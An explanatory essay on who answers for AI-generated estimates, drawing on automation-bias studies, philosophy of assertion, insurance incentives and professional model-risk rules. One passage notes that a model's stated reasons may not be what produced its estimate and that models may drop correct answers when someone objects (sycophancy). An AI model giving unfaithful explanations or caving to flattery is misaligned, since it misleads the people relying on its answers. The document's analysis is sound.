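Psychologists studied how people check automated advice long before language models existed. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time. Researchers call this tendency to trust a machine over better evidence "automation bias".

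The same three researchers tested accountability as a remedy in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students did a similar task, in which they could check the aid just by looking at the gauges, and the researchers held some of them accountable for how they performed. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

Professionals may respond differently to accountability. In a small study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), telling pilots that they would have to answer for their performance made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers had not assigned that feeling at random, so careful pilots may have been more likely to report it.

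Later research shows that professionals also accept wrong answers from language models. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4, then a leading model, would tend to get it wrong. About 84 percent of the consultants working without the model solved it, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those who used it. The researchers did not vary accountability, so they did not test whether consultants would have done better if they had to defend their answers.

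To test directly whether accountability reduces errors, researchers could give professionals the same model and tell a random half that they must explain their answers to a client. The test should also vary how hard the answers are to check. Accountability should help most with errors that are quick to check, such as a wrong book title. A forecast about next year can't be checked against the outcome when it is made. Someone accountable for it can examine its assumptions and compare it with other estimates, but may still be unable to tell whether it is wrong.

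### Whether a claim needs someone behind it

Some philosophers think that a claim without a responsible author is not really an assertion. Robert Brandom argued in *Asserting* (1983) that someone who asserts a claim commits to justifying it if challenged and licenses others to repeat it. Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), held that a speaker who tells someone something assures them that it is true. On this view, the listener's reason for belief comes partly from the speaker's willingness to answer for the claim, an assurance that evidence such as a footprint cannot give.

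In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and others can sanction it for getting things wrong. They think some models trained for correctness may meet the first condition but not the second. A person can still use a model to make an assertion on their behalf. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's words, which fits this account.

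Butlin and Viebahn's condition concerns sanctions by the people the system deals with. Even if low rewards in training count as sanctions, someone who receives a bad answer usually has no part in the training.

Other philosophers put more weight on reliability. Jennifer Lackey describes a teacher who does not believe in evolution but teaches it accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils can still learn the truth from her. If speakers need not believe what they say, they may not need to be willing to take responsibility for it either, although the teacher's employer can still hold her to the curriculum. In a simpler case, a traveller can learn the temperature from a thermometer, which cannot take responsibility for its reading.

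Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller take a position between the two in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020). They call machine outputs that work much like human testimony in some settings "quasi-testimony" rather than testimony, because machines make different kinds of errors and lack a human speaker's moral standing. One difference they listed, that a machine can speak only in narrow contexts prepared in advance, no longer describes language models well.

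The argument for reliability is strong when a model has a scored record on similar questions, because the record is grounds for trust whether or not the model asserts anything. It does not help much with a claim in a consultant's report if nobody has scored similar claims, and the reader then depends on somebody having checked it. Reliability also doesn't settle who should be liable for an error. A hospital has good reason to believe a thermometer that is right 99 percent of the time, but a patient harmed by a wrong reading still needs someone to complain to.

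### What could take the author's place

An accountable author helps the person relying on an estimate in several ways. The table outlines whether four other arrangements could provide the same help when the estimate comes from a model.

| What may be lost | Liable operator | Professional's signature | Insurance | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reason to check this case | Partly | Yes, if the signer can check | Only if the insurer requires it | No |
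| A cost to overclaiming | Yes, if people claim | Yes | Partly, through premiums | Yes, under a proper rule |
| A reason to decline to answer | Yes | Yes | Yes, through exclusions | Only if the rule rewards it |
| A person who can be questioned | Sometimes | Yes | No | No |
| Compensation | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |

A published score measures performance over many cases. If the shopkeeper mistypes the planned reopening date, a model with an excellent record may still give him a confident forecast for the wrong month. A roads engineer who signs the estimate has a reason to question a date that looks odd. Operators can add automatic checks for common mistakes, but they seldom have a person examine each answer.

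Scoring can deter a developer from overclaiming, because a poor result may lose it customers. It can also make a model less likely to answer when it would be guessing, provided that the scoring rule does not reward guesses. Operators and professionals can decline whole classes of questions, and an insurer can push them to do so by excluding those questions from cover. But an operator worried about lawsuits may also block questions that its model answers well.

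A model can give a reason for its estimate on request, but that reason may not be what led to the estimate. The model may also abandon a correct answer when someone objects, as the tests of sycophancy showed. A professional can change her mind too, but a client can ask her what she checked and hold her accountable for her answer later.

Insurance is the most dependable source of compensation, since the operator or professional may not have enough money to pay. But it can reduce the incentive to check estimates. Suppose a consultant can spend $500 on a check that has a one in 50 chance of preventing a client's loss of $100,000. The check prevents an average loss of $2,000. If the consultant pays only the first $10,000 of any claim, the check saves him $200 on average, so he would lose an average of $300 by doing it. His insurer can correct this by requiring the check or by raising the premium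 after a claim.

### When the signer cannot check

A professional's signature on a model's estimate is useful only if the professional can tell good estimates from bad ones. Suppose a model produces 1,000 estimates, of which 50 are badly wrong, and two professionals each reject 100 of them. The first judges by neatness and tone, which are unrelated to accuracy. She approves 900 estimates, about 45 of them wrong, so the error rate is still 5 percent. The second rejects 30 of the bad estimates and, by mistake, 70 good ones, so 20 of the 900 she approves are wrong, or 2.2 percent.

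A client cannot tell from a signature whether the professional was able to check the model's estimate. She may owe compensation for an error either way, but her signature makes the estimates more accurate only if she can check them and does. Larger penalties for professionals who cannot check would not help unless they led them to learn how, hire someone who can, or refuse to sign. An employer that allows only a few minutes for each estimate can turn even an expert's signature into a formality and leave her to take the blame.

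Some professions already have rules for relying on models that their members did not build. Under the American actuarial standard on modelling, Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56, an actuary may use someone else's model that she has limited ability to understand, but she should tell the client how far she relies on it. She should also make a reasonable attempt to understand its intended purpose, general operation, main sensitivities, strengths and limitations.

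In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance asking banks to subject models to "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough influence to get them fixed. The regulators also asked banks to monitor models in use and compare their outputs with actual outcomes. Banks remained responsible for validating models they bought from other companies.

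These methods suit a bank model that estimates the chance of default for thousands of similar loans, because the bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid. They are harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, which answers a different question each time and which its supplier may replace within months. A bank could still test a fixed version of the language model on a narrow task, such as forecasting late payments, and repeat the test after every update.

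There may be no comparable set of outcomes for a single estimate, such as the cost of a university merger. The professional can still redo the sums, read the sources, compare the costs of earlier mergers and see how much the total changes when an assumption changes. If she signs for those checks and lists the parts she could not test, the client at least knows what her signature covers.
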